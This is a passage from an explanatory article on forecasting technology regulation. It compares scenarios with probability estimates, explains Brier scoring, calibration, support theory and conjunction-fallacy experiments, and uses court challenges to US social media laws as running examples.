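# Scenarios and Probabilities in Forecasting Technology Regulation

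## Scenarios, probability estimates and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting technology regulation means estimating whether, when and in what form a legislature, an agency or a court will change the rules for a technology. Companies do it to decide when to spend money on compliance, investors to price a risk, and campaigners to choose where to put their effort. One broad approach is to write scenarios, which describe a few possible futures, with or without probabilities. The other is to give a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, adding up to 100%.

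The scenario format might distort people's probabilities by pushing them towards 0 or 100%, or by leading people to overlook outcomes between the headline possibilities, such as a ruling that upholds part of a law. No known study has scored scenario planning, expert elicitation and forecasting tournaments on the same regulatory questions, so the evidence has to come from separate records, which differ in their questions, time spans and scoring.

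### One question in four forms

On 13 November 2026 NetChoice, a trade group of technology companies including TikTok and Meta, sued New York over S4505, a law that will require social media services to display state-written warning messages. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) announced the suit for the group and objected that the state was turning private companies into its mouthpieces. A forecaster asked whether a court will strike down the law could answer in any of the forms below. The figures are illustrative.

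| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Three scenarios | (1) A judge holds that the state may not dictate speech, and the labels never appear. (2) A judge treats the labels like health warnings on cigarettes, and every large platform displays them. (3) Other states copy the law, courts disagree, and the Supreme Court takes a case. |
| Yes-or-no probability | 60% that a court blocks at least part of the law by the end of 2027; 40% that none does |
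| Probabilities over several outcomes | By the end of 2027, a court blocks the whole law: 45%. It blocks part: 15%. It rules and blocks nothing: 25%. No court has ruled: 15% |
| Distribution over dates | First ruling in the first half of 2027 or earlier: 50%. In the second half: 35%. Later or never: 15% |

Unlike the numbers, the scenarios include reasons, and a platform's lawyers can ask what they would do in each. But the scenarios are not a complete set of distinct outcomes. The third could happen whether or not the law survives, and none of them covers a judge blocking one section and leaving the rest in force. The 60% in the second row includes that possibility, but the figure doesn't show that a quarter of it represents a partial result. A manager deciding when to hire engineers needs the last row.

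The form of a forecast can also change the beliefs people report. People tend to judge an event more probable when it is split into detailed parts, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Their judgments also shift with the number of categories they are offered, which psychologists call partition dependence.

All the numerical forms need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecast question. Here the criteria would have to specify whether a temporary order counts, or only a final judgment. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes how this works on a public platform run by RAND, an American research organisation. Staff break a broad policy question into narrower ones and explain under each how they will judge the answer, sometimes with details on borderline cases. Participants enter a probability from 0 to 100% with a written reason.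 Staff then settle the question and score the participants.

### Where the methods come from

Scenario planning, which means preparing for several contrasting futures without trying to predict which will happen, began with the physicist Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND in the 1950s. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union for the US Air Force. Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell later brought scenarios into corporate planning and changed them from sequences of events into pictures of alternative end states. Wilson's team attached rough probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market. Wack's team refused to, and Wilson later gave up the practice too.

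One of Shell's first trials of scenario planning concerned regulation. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how planners at the French subsidiary combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would liberalise an oil regime that limited Shell's market share. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack found them of little use, because combining obvious uncertainties gave managers only obvious and conflicting strategies. The planners based later sets on a study of what each oil-producing country would want to do. In September 1972 they showed Shell's top management one family of scenarios with an oil supply disruption and another without. They placed the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

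RAND also produced Delphi, an early form of structured expert elicitation, which is a fixed procedure for drawing probabilities or ranges from experts and combining them. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave a group a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback on the group's opinions in between. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed the method's three basic features as anonymity, feedback over several rounds, and a statistical summary as the group's answer. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four rounds, in which anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider it.

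Dalkey reported that answers converged, mostly between the first and second rounds, and became more accurate where they could be checked. Convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since people may drift towards the majority. In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND study, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated and called for more rigorous questionnaires. In several later protocols, experts give probabilities or ranges that can be checked against events.

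A forecasting tournament is a contest in which many people give probabilities for well-defined events and the organisers score them on the results. The best-known series came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* states that the programme aimed to make intelligence forecasts sharper and timelier by weighting and combining the judgments of many analysts. The contest began in 2011, and a university team called the Good Judgment Project won it. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, who ran that team, explain in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that numbers matter because a prediction that something "might happen" can mean 10% or 90%, so its author can never be wrong.

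In a prediction market, traders buy and sell event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 60 cents, people can read the price as a 60% probability. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, agreed in June 1993 not to act against a small academic market at the University of Iowa, according to a CFTC notice (2026). The agency approved the first fully regulated exchange of this kind in 2004. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) reports that yearly trading on registered prediction markets had passed $25 billion by 2025.

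### The Brier score

Tournament organisers took their method of grading probabilities from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that under the usual grading schemes, forecasters could score better by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score meant to remove that incentive.

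Take a question with r possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The forecaster gives them probabilities f₁ to f_r, which add up to 1. Afterwards, o equals 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for each of the others. The score is

B = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_r − o_r)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect. The worst possible score is 2, for complete certainty in something that does not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a court will block a law. If the court blocks it, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If the court does not, it is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 either way.

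The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises misplaced confidence heavily. Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023), a classroom handout, gives a 70% forecast a score of 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not. Raising the forecast to 90% lowers the score by 0.16 if the event happens and raises it by 0.64 if it does not, so the change improves the expected score only if the event's real chance is above 80%. In general, if the real chance is p, the expected score for a forecast of f is 2p(1 − f)² + 2(1 − p)f². This is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

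Published scores are directly comparable only if they use the same formula and the same list of outcomes. Many authors use a shorter formula, set out in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, that counts only the squared gap for the event itself. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives exactly half the figures above for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a New York court blocks part of the warning-label law by the end of 2027. Under the longer formula, the 60% yes-or-no forecast then scores 0.32, while the four-outcome forecast from the same person, with the same beliefs, scores 1.01. On the four-outcome list, a forecaster who had considered only total victory and total defeat, at 60% and 40%, would score 1.52.

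### Accuracy and calibration

In everyday use, accuracy is the share of correct calls, which for probabilities usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. Tetlock and Mellers's team reported that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side for 86.2% of daily forecasts. This measure is easy to grasp, but it treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as the same call. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* describes a forecaster who answers 51% for events that happen and 49% for events that do not. That forecaster makes the right call every time but earns a Brier score of 0.48, barely better than a coin-flipper's.

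Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many laws a 70% chance of surviving in court, about 70% of them survive. Suppose two forecasters each predict that ten laws will survive, one at 70% and the other at 99%, and seven do. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but the first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.42 on average, while the second scores 0.59.

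A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Brier gave the example of ten occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42, without ever telling a wet day from a dry one. The actual forecasts varied from case to case and scored a better 0.19. Statisticians call the ability to tell cases apart discrimination, and they can split a Brier score into parts that measure it and calibration separately. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the standard methods for this assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Forecasts of regulation seldom meet that assumption.

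### Why regulation is awkward to forecast

A rule passes through stages: proposal, adoption, challenge in court and enforcement. The CFTC's rule on event contracts is an example, and it governs markets that people use for forecasting. The agency asked for views in 2008 and adopted a rule in 2011. It rejected one exchange's contracts in 2012 and another's in 2023, which led to a court decision. It proposed a revision in 2024, withdrew it in 2026, and published a new proposal for comment in June of that year. A forecast of whether the 2024 proposal would become law therefore took two years to resolve as "no".

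Probabilities multiply across such stages. Suppose an agency has an 80% chance of adopting a rule, the rule then has a 60% chance of surviving in court, and the agency then has a 70% chance of enforcing it within a year. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three happen is about 34%.

Legal delays to a technology law can last longer than the period a forecasting tournament's questions cover. The IARPA tournament's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, according to Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A court order blocked Florida's law on how social media companies moderate political content in 2021. The case went to the Supreme Court, returned to the lower courts and was still heading for trial in June 2026, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally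 Impossible” To Obey* (2026).

Unlike the weather, the people involved in regulation also react to one another. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* describes exchanges and state gambling authorities fighting in court over whether federal law covers event contracts, while the CFTC seeks to join some of those cases and files others itself. A legislature may redraft a bill because its lawyers expect to lose in court. A forecast can also change the outcome it describes if officials believe it.

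A base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened before, is also hard to estimate because the cases are few and varied, and there is no agreement on which laws are of the same kind. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis attacked the decision in *netchoice*, Techdirt's running commentary on such suits. The same month, news came that a federal judge had blocked the age checks and parental consent rules in a Nebraska law. This was only a partial win for the companies. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) noted that the judge left standing a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages.

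Small samples also make scores less reliable. If a forecaster correctly assigns an 80% probability to each of ten independent events, seven or fewer will still occur about a third of the time. The problem is worse for court challenges to similar laws, which are not independent because one Supreme Court decision can affect a dozen of them at once.

### What scenario planners want from scenarios

Many scenario planners would say that scoring misses the point of scenarios. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article on Shell's practice says it "has never really been about predicting the future". Kahn answered critics who called scenarios unrealistic by saying that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device" but exists to stimulate and discipline the imagination. Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, quote that reply and apply the method to a regulatory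 problem, the global governance of nanotechnology. They wanted scientists and policymakers to share a language for discussing the risks, and a Brier score would not measure whether they achieved that.

Millett lists the planners' reasons for leaving probabilities out. A number makes a story look like a forecast, and managers then prepare only for the likeliest one, even though an unlikely scenario may pose the greatest threat. Numbers also suggest a precision that nobody has. And teams can usually agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) states the modern version of the principle, that a scenario must be possible but need not be likely, and that planners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. On this view, the proper test of scenarios is whether people prepared better. Wack's own evidence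 on this is mixed. Shell's planners had anticipated the oil shock, but no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations.

Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, doubts that anyone treats scenarios equally. Teams and executives favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking, and explicit probabilities force them to consider likely futures they dislike. Even Wack's team used likelihood, calling one 1972 family of scenarios the most likely outcome and discrediting a rival scenario by showing that it needed three "miracles" at once. The first miracle was finding enough oil in every region. Shell's exploration staff had put the chance at 30% for each region alone and very low for all of them together.

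So the planners' defence is strongest when people use scenarios to start a discussion or rehearse a response, and weaker when they treat them as a guide to what will happen, as some teachers of forecasting encourage them to do. The OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* treats scenarios as a way of generating forecasts, often a best, a middle and a worst case, though it warns that each may have a low probability. A company that budgets for the middle case has made a probability judgment, even if nobody wrote it down, and a researcher can ask for that judgment and score it.

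## Theory: what happens to probabilities when the future is divided into scenarios

A company that budgets from scenarios has to turn them into numbers, and it can make mistakes in doing so even if each scenario is well written. Simple arithmetic shows four ways this happens. The figures in the examples are illustrative.

### Detail lowers the probability

Most scenarios are chains of events. Suppose a planner describes a future in which Congress passes a law on children's use of social media, the agency in charge writes its rules on time, no court blocks them, the platforms comply, and the next administration keeps the rules. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that it fails at the first step is 20%, at the second 16%, and so on down to 8% at the last. The full scenario is more likely than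 failure at any particular step, but the chance that it fails somewhere is about 67%.

People often misjudge such chains. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, explain that people may start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps. In their example, a system has 100 components, each with a 90% chance of working, and the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 38,000. They also warn that a detailed scenario can make people too confident that it will happen. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. Once people vividly imagine one route to an outcome, they may also struggle to imagine others.

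### Leaving out the middle

Suppose a state's age-check law has a 35% chance of surviving in court, a 35% chance of falling, and a 30% chance of a mixed outcome. A planner who writes one scenario for victory and one for defeat, and treats them as equally likely, is in effect forecasting a 50% chance of each and no chance of a mixed outcome. Here is how that forecast's Brier scores compare with those of a forecast of the true chances (lower is better).

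| Ruling | True chance | Score for 35/30/35 | Score for 50/0/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 35% | 0.635 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 30% | 0.735 | 1.50 |
| Struck down | 35% | 0.635 | 0.50 |
| Expected score | | 0.665 | 0.80 |

The planner does worse on average but better in the 70% of cases that end in a clear result, so a single case will usually make the worse forecast look better. Even over ten independent cases, the planner still does better if no more than one is mixed, which happens about 15% of the time. Court challenges to similar laws are seldom independent, so the mistake can take longer to detect.

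The same omission pushes lopsided forecasts towards the extremes. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of surviving, a 30% chance of a mixed ruling and a 10% chance of being struck down. If a planner drops the mixed ruling and divides its 30% between the other two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, the forecast chance of survival rises to 86% without any new evidence. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.54 to 0.70.

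When it is possible that none of the scenarios in a set will happen, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, suggest giving a probability to "something else". But Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, object that outcomes in this catch-all category can still take people by surprise. They want planners to move as many possibilities as they can out of it by naming them. This is fairly easy for court cases, because lawyers know the usual mixed results, such as a judge blocking some sections of a law or a higher court sending the case back.

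### Treating extremes as typical cases

When a forecast concerns a quantity, such as the number of months until a rule takes effect, planners often describe a best, a middle and a worst case and then average the three. Suppose the delay follows a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6. The planners choose very extreme outer cases, the 1st and 99th percentiles (10 and 38 months). If they weight all three cases equally, the average is still 24 months, but the standard deviation rises to 11.4 months, about 1.9 times the true figure. They are then planning as if a delay of 38 months or more had a 33% chance, when its true chance is 1%.

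Three cases can represent a distribution well if their weights suit their positions. Oil companies often estimate how much oil a field holds with Swanson's rule, which Roy Swanson proposed in an internal Exxon memo in 1972. It assigns weights of 30% to the 10th percentile, 40% to the median and 30% to the 90th percentile. For a normal distribution, this gives a standard deviation within 1% of the true one. Equal weights do just as well if the outer cases are at the 11th and 89th percentiles. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) lists this shortcut among several alternatives. If the outer cases are at the 1st and 99th percentiles, the weights must be about 9%, 82% and 9% to match the standard deviation.

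Legal delays are rarely symmetrical. A ruling cannot come before the lawsuit, but a case can last for years, and Swanson's rule is inaccurate for distributions with a long tail on one side. Bickel and colleagues examined its errors on log-normal distributions, which are common for quantities that cannot fall below zero but are occasionally very large. The rule underestimated the mean by about 10% for modestly skewed distributions and by up to 45% for strongly skewed ones. In both cases, it underestimated the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by at least 80%. Bickel and colleagues recommend applying the rule to the logarithm of the quantity, which removes nearly all of the error for log-normal distributions.

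They also warn that three cases with the right mean and spread can still give the wrong chance of exceeding a particular threshold. A company that needs to know how likely the delay is to exceed three years should ask for that probability directly.

### Counting the categories

A simple model of partition dependence treats it as a pull towards equal shares. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has a 10% chance of passing, but reports a figure that gives 80% weight to that belief and 20% to an equal split among the categories on the form.

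- With two categories, "passes" and "fails", the report is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.
- If "passes" becomes four categories, for instance a strict law, a weak one, a delayed one and one limited to minors, they have four of the five equal shares, and the total for passing is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%.
- If "fails" becomes four categories instead, the report for "passes" is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

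One belief has produced three different answers, and the highest is twice the lowest.

The most common way of building scenarios creates this problem by design. In Intuitive Logics, as Derbyshire and colleagues describe it, a team picks the two issues that combine the greatest uncertainty with the greatest impact and takes two "extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes for each. Combining them gives four scenarios. If one of the issues is whether the bill passes, it passes in half the scenarios, however unlikely that is. The forecaster in the example would give the bill an 18% chance of passing, but a team that weights the four scenarios equally would plan as if the chance were 50%. The method also leaves out intermediate outcomes, because the team describes only the two extremes of each issue.

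### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of several of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). Their starting point is that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

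P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory's central assumption is about unpacking. If someone splits A into explicit parts A₁ and A₂ that do not overlap, the parts together have at least as much support as the whole had, and usually more:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

One reason is that the list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten.

Suppose a lawyer's support for the three possible rulings on a law is 4 for upheld, 3 for mixed and 4 for struck down. If a form lists all three side by side, the lawyer's probabilities are 36%, 27% and 36%. If someone instead asks about each ruling separately, against "any other result", the lawyer gives that vague phrase less support than the rulings it covers, say 5 instead of 7 when the question is about upholding or striking down, and 6 instead of 8 when it is about a mixed ruling. The probabilities are then 44%, 33% and 44%, which add up to 122%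 before rounding. Psychologists call this subadditivity.

This excess does not appear when there are only two possibilities. The formula makes the chances of "upheld" and "not upheld" add up to 100% however much support each has, so a forecaster can give consistent answers to a yes-or-no question without having thought of everything.

The theory predicts that listing several ways for a law to survive raises its judged chance of surviving, and that listing several ways for it to fall lowers that chance. A mixed ruling included only in "any other result" gets too little weight. The formula also allows a detailed story to have more support than the broader event that includes it, although the story cannot be more probable than that event.

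Support theory does not predict which wording leads to the most accurate forecast. Listing mixed rulings will probably help a forecaster who had forgotten about them, but one who had already allowed for them may then give too high a probability. *Support Theory* reports less subadditivity when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 100 similar laws would survive, provided people can agree on which laws are similar.

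### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Both sides of this argument accept much of the arithmetic. Goodwin and Wright write that any single scenario has an "infinitesimal" probability of happening exactly as described. They value a set of scenarios for showing the range of futures a company should plan for, without putting a number on each uncertainty. Wheatcroft and colleagues similarly consider the probability of an energy scenario arguably meaningless, because a scenario may specify the price of electricity over time, but the real price will almost certainly follow some other path.

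In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, a set of slides on energy forecasts, the engineer Granger Morgan starts from the same fact but concludes that one can attach probabilities to regions of outcomes, though not to single lines. The same approach works for regulation. "No court has blocked any part of the law by the end of 2027" is a region, so a forecaster can give it a probability and be scored on it, whereas "A judge compares the warning labels to those on cigarettes, and every large platform displays them" is a single line.

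Millett favours probabilities where the team and the organisation are comfortable with them. He answers another common objection, that probabilities only extend past trends, by arguing that they can also express judgment and imagination, and that people can revise them as news arrives. The scenario method he used at Battelle, a research institute, is an example. A team listed up to 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible states with a starting probability for each state, and estimated how each state would affect the others. A computer program adjusted the starting probabilities and ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up. People could criticise the team's assumptions, but the method requires a great many of them. With 24 factors and three states each, the team would need almost 5,000 estimates of how one state affects another. Millett concedes that probabilities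 take more time, research and thought than most scenario workshops allow.

Shell's Pierre Wack reportedly called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking", and later writers have argued for this view. *The siren call of probability* (Derbyshire, 2017) questioned the widespread use of probability for thinking about the future. Derbyshire and colleagues later pointed out that people must list every possibility before they can assign probabilities, whereas surprises come from possibilities nobody has thought of.

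Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, looks for an alternative in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed that people judge a possible outcome by how surprised they would be if it happened. Degrees of surprise do not have to add up to 100%, so a planner can add a mixed ruling to the list without taking anything away from the other outcomes. But a company can't use degrees of surprise to decide how much more to spend on preparing for one unsurprising outcome than for another, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

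Planners who avoid probabilities usually ask whether a scenario is plausible, but people may interpret this as a question about probability. Derbyshire and colleagues asked participants in an experiment for extreme high and low values for outcomes related to the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. Participants told to keep their values "plausible" gave much the same answers as those told to keep them "probable". Only the instruction to give "surprising" values produced more extreme answers. These results undercut the claim that plausibility frees people from thinking about likelihood, but planners can still widen the range without numerical probabilities by asking for surprising values.

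In 2014 a manager at National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, said that the company attached no probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to think of each as equally plausible. Wheatcroft and colleagues reply that this could amount to saying that no scenario is more likely than another, which is itself a judgment about likelihood.

Scenarios can also fail to cover the range of possible futures. Goodwin and Wright describe an exercise that one of them ran for the mortgage business of a large European bank a few months before the American sub-prime crisis. The directors chose interest-only mortgages and the health of the mortgage-broker business as the two main uncertainties. They recognised none of the factors that could lead to the crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to risky borrowers at the time. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of whether scenario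 planning improves company performance, with replies from 22 water firms and 25 IT firms, too few to support even a tentative conclusion. Their case against forecasting is stronger than their case for scenarios. Rare events have so few past examples that nobody can check whether an expert's 2% should have been 10%.

In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramirez and Selin argue that scenario planners should move beyond the choice between the two camps and try a richer set of combinations. One such combination comes from economics. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), Adrian, Giannone and colleagues start with a central bank's scenarios and a separate statistical forecast. They turn each scenario into a full probability distribution, then choose weights that make the mixture of scenarios match the statistical forecast as closely as possible. They also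 add an artificial "backstop" scenario to cover outcomes that the others miss, and a large weight on it suggests that the set is incomplete. They tested the method on scenarios that Federal Reserve staff had prepared in December 2007 and December 2018, and found that neither set included a severe downturn. Forecasters of technology laws would struggle to use this method because they seldom have a statistical forecast to compare their scenarios with.

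### Decisions without probabilities

A different argument against probabilities is that good decisions may not need them. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 instructions to American agencies on weighing the costs and benefits of a rule, allows them to present separate scenarios without estimating their relative likelihood when scientific uncertainty is very large. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) complains that the circular does not explain how to develop scenarios or what to do with the results, and describes several methods that could help.

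Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test each of a set of candidate policies against hundreds to hundreds of thousands of possible futures. They pick out the policies that do well in most of those futures, search the results for the conditions in which these policies fail, redesign the policies and run the tests again. They end up with a policy that works acceptably in a wide range of futures and a description of the conditions in which it would still fail.

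For example, a platform might have to decide how to prepare for a warning-label law. The table gives the cost of each option in millions of dollars. The last column gives the option's largest regret, which is the most the platform could pay above the cost of the cheapest option for the ruling that occurs.

| Option | Law upheld | Mixed ruling | Law struck down | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
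| Build everything now | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Build a basic version and extend it if necessary | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for the ruling | 30 | 15 | 0 | 18 |

The basic version has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice under a rule called least worst regret. The rule seems to need no probabilities. Wheatcroft and colleagues think the evidence for using it is weak, and they point out that anyone who leaves out a scenario as too unlikely has already made a judgment about probability. That judgment can change which option is best under the rule. If the company drops the scenario in which the law is upheld, the largest regret from waiting falls to 7, and waiting becomes the best choice.

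Farber sees several attractions in another method, α-maxmin. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, and the weight on the worst, α, reflects how pessimistic the decision-maker is. In the example, the company should wait if α is below one third, build the basic version if α is between one third and two thirds, and build everything now if α is higher. The method is simple, and elected officials can understand the choice it gives them. But it uses only the best and worst results, so the cost of waiting under a mixed ruling could rise from 15 to 25 without changing the recommendation. Farber describes a variant that also includes the average of the better-understood outcomes in between, but it requires some knowledge of their probabilities.

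Probabilities therefore tend to return, though they may not have to be precise. Morgan recommends working backwards from the decision by asking whether a different forecast would change it. If it would, and nobody can make a precise enough forecast, he advises looking for choices that are robust or can be made in stages. In the example, if the chance of a mixed ruling is 30%, the basic version has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance that the law is upheld is between about 15% and 67%. Forecasts of 35% and 50% would therefore lead to the same choice, and the company gains nothing by settling the disagreement between them. It does need to know whether the true chance is below 15%, which it cannot learn from the scenarios alone.

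## Laboratory experiments on scenario framing

Psychologists have tested for several of these errors by randomly assigning people to different forms of the same question. A large enough gap between the groups' answers can be attributed to the form, even if the researchers don't know the true probability. Most of the questions are about weather, sport, medicine or invented people, so applying each result to forecasts of regulation takes some judgment.

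### Adding a cause to the story

Two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule when the two events make a good story. Their participants included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended in 1983. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

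Two other questions, one of them given to students, showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that suits very small probabilities.

| Event in 1983 | Cause added in the longer version | Who answered | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
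| 30% fall in American oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break in US-Soviet relations would be if Russia invaded Poland than to judge how likely the two events are together. People consider a break fairly likely after an invasion, and this raises their estimate for both events happening. Tversky and Kahneman think the gap is smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

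Planners' stories nearly always supply causes, so the direction of the effect probably carries over to regulation. "Congress passes a law on children's data after a huge leak" is likely to seem more probable than it should. The size of the effect may not carry over, because all three events were very unlikely, and a forecaster cannot triple a probability of 60%. The gap of a third of a percentage point would make almost no difference to a Brier score, but it could matter to a company that multiplies probabilities by costs. If a ban would cost the company $1 billion, a probability of 0.14% implies an expected loss of $1.4 million, and 0.47% implies $4.7 million.

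Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a man under police investigation to 171 students. One group judged how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, and the other judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. A forecaster who predicts that an agency will delay a rule because a trade group has threatened to sue is adding the same kind of detail.

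Each person in these experiments saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The researchers also asked people to compare the two versions directly. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

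Training in statistics helped only when the question made the overlap obvious. Among 32 doctoral students in decision science who ranked eight statements about Linda, 85% made the mistake. When 64 graduate students with several statistics courses rated the two key statements on a scale, 36% did. Medical knowledge did not prevent the mistake. Practising physicians ranked the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. They tended to judge partial paralysis, which is not typical of the condition, less likely than partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, 91% made the mistake on average.

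Some psychologists object that participants' answers reflect a sensible reading of the question. "Linda is a bank teller" can suggest that she is not a feminist, and in conversation "probable" may mean something closer to "a good description". Tversky and Kahneman tested this objection in several ways, including a bet that did not mention probability. A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared during 20 rolls. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never appear without it. Misunderstood wording cannot explain that choice. However, Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce mistakes, so the percentages do not show how often forecasters go wrong in ordinary work.

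Their advice on scenarios is close to that of many planners. They consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate those probabilities.

### Imagining one outcome

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season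 game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

Earlier researchers had found that people consider an event more likely after explaining how it might happen. Carroll asked some participants to explain the event as well as imagine it, and this made no further difference. The result suggests that even a scenario with little reasoning could make the event it describes seem more likely. But predictions of the season record did not shift, which is a reason to expect a modest and unreliable effect. Each student also pictured only one outcome. If a planning team writes one scenario in which a court upholds a law and another in which it strikes the law down, the two effects may roughly cancel out. A partial ruling would not seem more likely unless the team wrote a scenario for it too.

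Asking people to come up with many scenarios for an outcome may make it seem less likely. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe an experiment in which Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, because most people struggled to think of more than about eight. Similarly, a team that has to invent a dozen ways for a law to fail may end up more confident that it will survive. A team that reads a dozen ready-made ways would be more likely to lose confidence, as support theory predicts for unpacking.

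### The number of categories

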